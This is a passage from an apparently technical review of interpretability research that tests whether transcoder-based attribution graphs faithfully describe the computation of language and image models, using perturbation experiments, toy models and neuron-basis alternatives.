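A case study needs only a few effects to be predicted correctly, while the third test compares the entire change in the model's state with the prediction. Suppose a perturbation moves the state by 1 unit towards "Austin" and by 3 units in unrelated directions. A prediction of only the "Austin" part would be exactly right about "Austin" but have a cosine of 0.32 with the actual change.

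Constrained patching also leaves fewer layers in which errors can build up. A patch over layers 1 to 12 of 18L inserts the intended change at each of those layers, so only the last few respond freely. The third test measures the error between the two models at every layer after the disturbance. It also averages over many disturbances, whereas in the case studies the researchers chose the features and layer ranges.

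These differences help explain the successes, but they don't make the untested parts of a graph more reliable. A path through many layers deserves less trust than a short one until someone perturbs its intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues want to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They report reasonably good predictions a few layers downstream and much worse ones many layers downstream. They conclude that the circuit descriptions may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level", with substantial room for improvement.

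### Coarse predictions in image models

Later work on image generators supports the idea that coarse predictions can hold over a long distance. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture in four steps. Each graph explains the activity of one feature, such as one for red areas of the image, at one step. The researchers judged their perturbations by the finished picture, so the effects also had to pass through 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

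One experiment used prompts such as "a white stop sign", which the model tends to draw in the usual red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the "red" feature together with three others and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. Each row of the table covers 240 pictures, from 8 prompts with 30 random starting points each.

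| Basis for choosing the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Activity on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Tendency to be active along with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

As in Anthropic's first test, the graph was a better guide than activity on the prompt. It beat a simpler method, choosing features that tend to be active along with "red", by only 5.4 points. That difference was not statistically significant, though perturbing the graph's choices destroyed the object less often. This comparison matters most here because the simpler method needs no graph. The graph's lead was larger on two other image models, at 81.9% against 62.7% on FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% against 41.4% on SD3.5-medium. An AI model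 did the labelling for those two, and the percentages cover only cases where the unperturbed model drew the usual colour.

Another experiment checked the graph's ranking of features. For a feature active on reflections, one source in the previous layer dominated the graph. Suppressing that source removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. Suppressing two other features from the same layer, with about 1% of that source's direct attribution, changed none of the 85 pictures.

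Mazur and colleagues also tested a negative edge, whose sign the influence measure would have discarded. In their graph for a "cat" feature, a feature active on the word "dog" suppresses cat features. Reversing this suppressor on prompts for a dog never produced a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined perturbation used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is hard to explain if the suppressor has no effect.

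The researchers had less freedom to choose perturbation strengths and graphs here than in Anthropic's case studies. They ran nearly every perturbation at only one or two strengths, and they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the perturbation later worked. But they found their targets through an exploratory search of roughly 2,000 features, so the success rates don't describe a typical feature. The graphs are also incomplete. For features in the image part of the model, earlier features account for 46% of the input that a pruned graph is meant to explain, and error nodes account for another 30%.

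## Tests against mechanisms known in advance

Nobody knows the true mechanism behind an answer from Haiku or 18L, so a graph of either that passes every perturbation test could still be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the mechanism of a toy model themselves, training a transcoder on the model, and comparing the transcoder's steps with the real ones. This can reveal possible errors, but toy models are too small to show how often those errors occur in a language model.

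### A memorised data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a one-layer model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. The model relies on ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For −3, the first term gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the sum is 3. Each number in the list has its own two neurons and doesn't affect the others.

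A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made a single input, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$, about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This "datapoint feature" adds up the first three inputs and, if the total is high enough, writes all three outputs at once. The model has no neuron that does this.

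The output on $p$ can still be exactly right. Suppose, for example, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$ the total is 3, so the feature has activity 1 and writes $[1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots]$. Olah found that the features for the three separate numbers also shifted to stay inactive on $p$. Suppose the first now reads $x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$, and the other two follow the same pattern. The input $[1, 0, 0]$ still gives $[1, 0, 0]$, but $[1, 1, 0]$ gives $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$. If inputs like $[1, 1, 0]$ are rare in training, the average error stays low.

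The datapoint feature makes the transcoder sparser, because it needs one active feature on $p$ instead of three. Olah found that datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and that whether they form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Language models probably do memorise some training text, and a datapoint feature for that text would be faithful. In a real model, the feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

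Suppressing the datapoint feature wouldn't reveal it either. Subtracting the feature's output on $p$ changes the model's output from $[1, 1, 1]$ to $[0, 0, 0]$, as a graph would predict, because the perturbation uses the transcoder's own decoder. Changing an input is a better test, because raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output of the real model, but the datapoint feature raises all three.

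Olah's proposed remedy builds this test into training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. "Jacobian matching" adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Calculating full Jacobians would be very expensive, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

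A transcoder can partly get around this penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, because these change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable anyway. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian contains small side effects that a clean explanation should leave out. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

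### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah also argues that transcoders can't differ too much from the model's own computation, because they have to match the model after every step. If two sorting algorithms must have the same memory contents after each step, they are probably the same algorithm. This constraint is looser for a CLT because its early features can write directly to later layers, so it can match every layer's output without using the steps in between.

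*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this on a model with hand-written weights. The model calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ and each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer compares the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

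The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $c$ and $d$ also differ, the four values add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both methods reconstructed the two layers perfectly. The second-layer PLT learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the model does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT replaced the model's two-step calculation with a lookup table, using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect a pair that doesn't differ.

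The sparsity penalty favors this rewrite because, once an early feature is active, having it also write the later result adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature. The penalty on a feature depends on its activity times the length of all its decoders joined into one vector. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty also applies a tanh function to each feature's activity times length, which flattens large values and further reduces what the extra decoders add.

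A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, but one for a realistic task could need far more features than a CLT has. According to the paper, this could lead CLTs to keep more of the intermediate steps.

Perturbations would catch the error only if they targeted the intermediate step. Suppressing one of the CLT's "true" features lowers the real model's answer, which agrees with the CLT's graph. This happens even if the patch covers only the first layer, because the second layer then receives smaller inputs. Setting $e$ to 0 while leaving $a$ and $b$ alone does expose the error. The model's answer becomes false, but the CLT predicts no change because its active features read only the original inputs. The California swap was a test of this kind. Anthropic's researchers could run it because their CLT had a "Texas" feature to replace, whereas this CLT has no separate step to perturb.

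Readers of an earlier online version disputed how much this matters. One reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an input where the two models' outputs differ. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would distinguish them. Another reader argued that a one-layer CLT could be faithful here, since one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange answered that it couldn't be, because the real circuit has two steps. Lange seems to be right for anyone who uses a graph to predict the effects of interventions, because the lookup table gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs but the wrong prediction when $e$ changes.

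### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a CLT collapse a chain of steps in the Copenhagen example. Merging a series of Copenhagen features may lose little if each one only strengthens the same signal. Omitting the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features is more serious, because the loop involves two different concepts.

They accepted this risk to make the graphs easier to read. Shorter paths have fewer links to interpret, and a CLT merges duplicate features without any clustering afterwards. It also reduces "chain-breaking", where one missing feature in a long chain prevents researchers from tracing the path further back. This trade-off is sensible for generating hypotheses, but less so for testing whether the model takes an intermediate step at all. CLTs don't always remove such steps, as "Texas" in the Dallas graph shows, but a step's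 absence from a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model skips it.

The ICML paper looked for the same bias in GPT-2 Small. In its CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Similarly trained PLTs had roughly equal numbers across layers. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, while the PLTs' contribution grew steadily with depth. Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT would also be somewhat skewed toward early layers, because it is designed to merge repeated features into the earliest one. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from different developers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

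The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains features for forms of "sell" and others for present-tense verbs in lists, which suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar, with a correction from memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, which makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

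To check that the verb features were real, researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the verb prompts and none of the controls. Steering them at a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar change worked on an invented licence. The steering result is less impressive than it sounds because these features are in layers 22 and 25, near the end of the model, and act on the output almost directly. The prompt results are better evidence that Gemma represents something general about verb lists. Neither result establishes that Gemma uses this representation to recall the licence, and the paper accepts that the CLT could be right in this case.

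### A task that researchers had already studied

Researchers have partly worked out, by other means, a few behaviours of small language models, which fall between toy models and Haiku in complexity. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines one of these. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used interventions to trace this ability to particular MLP neurons, which promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

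Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, with an average of 79 active per token. It built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features that contributed most to the most likely answers, and measured what they promoted when the starting year changed. Many of them favoured larger numbers, so in this respect the graph recovered the known mechanism. Finding these features took much less work than the original study did.

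The details matched less well. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. In ordinary text, that feature is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

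In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow features to the way training encourages sparse transcoders to represent a calculation. That would fit Olah's toy model, where sparsity also favoured a special case over a general rule. But Goodfire selected its features on a single prompt, which favours features specific to numbers near 11. It suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It also measured each feature's direct contribution to the output instead of perturbing GPT-2. The mismatch is a reason to suspect the CLT, but it doesn't show that the CLT misrepresents the mechanism, especially as the earlier account is incomplete.

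### Using the model's own neurons

One response to these problems is to build the graph from the underlying model's own neurons, so that it can't contain features that exist only in a transcoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, written for Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons let researchers study the model itself instead of a learned proxy.

The usual objection to using neurons is that they are too hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues found that both CLTs and PLTs did much better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Later evidence is more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues, whose neuron circuits reproduced the Dallas result, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

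*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when a prompt calls for the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though its inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

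Using a model's own neurons removes the gap between substitute and original, but an explanation short enough to read still leaves things out. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, though they make up a smaller share of its neurons.

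The links between neurons are approximate too. Arora and colleagues calculate them from gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, so a large perturbation can have effects that the graph doesn't predict. But when researchers switch off a neuron, they remove something the model itself computes, and the test involves no trained decoder that could make it succeed by construction.
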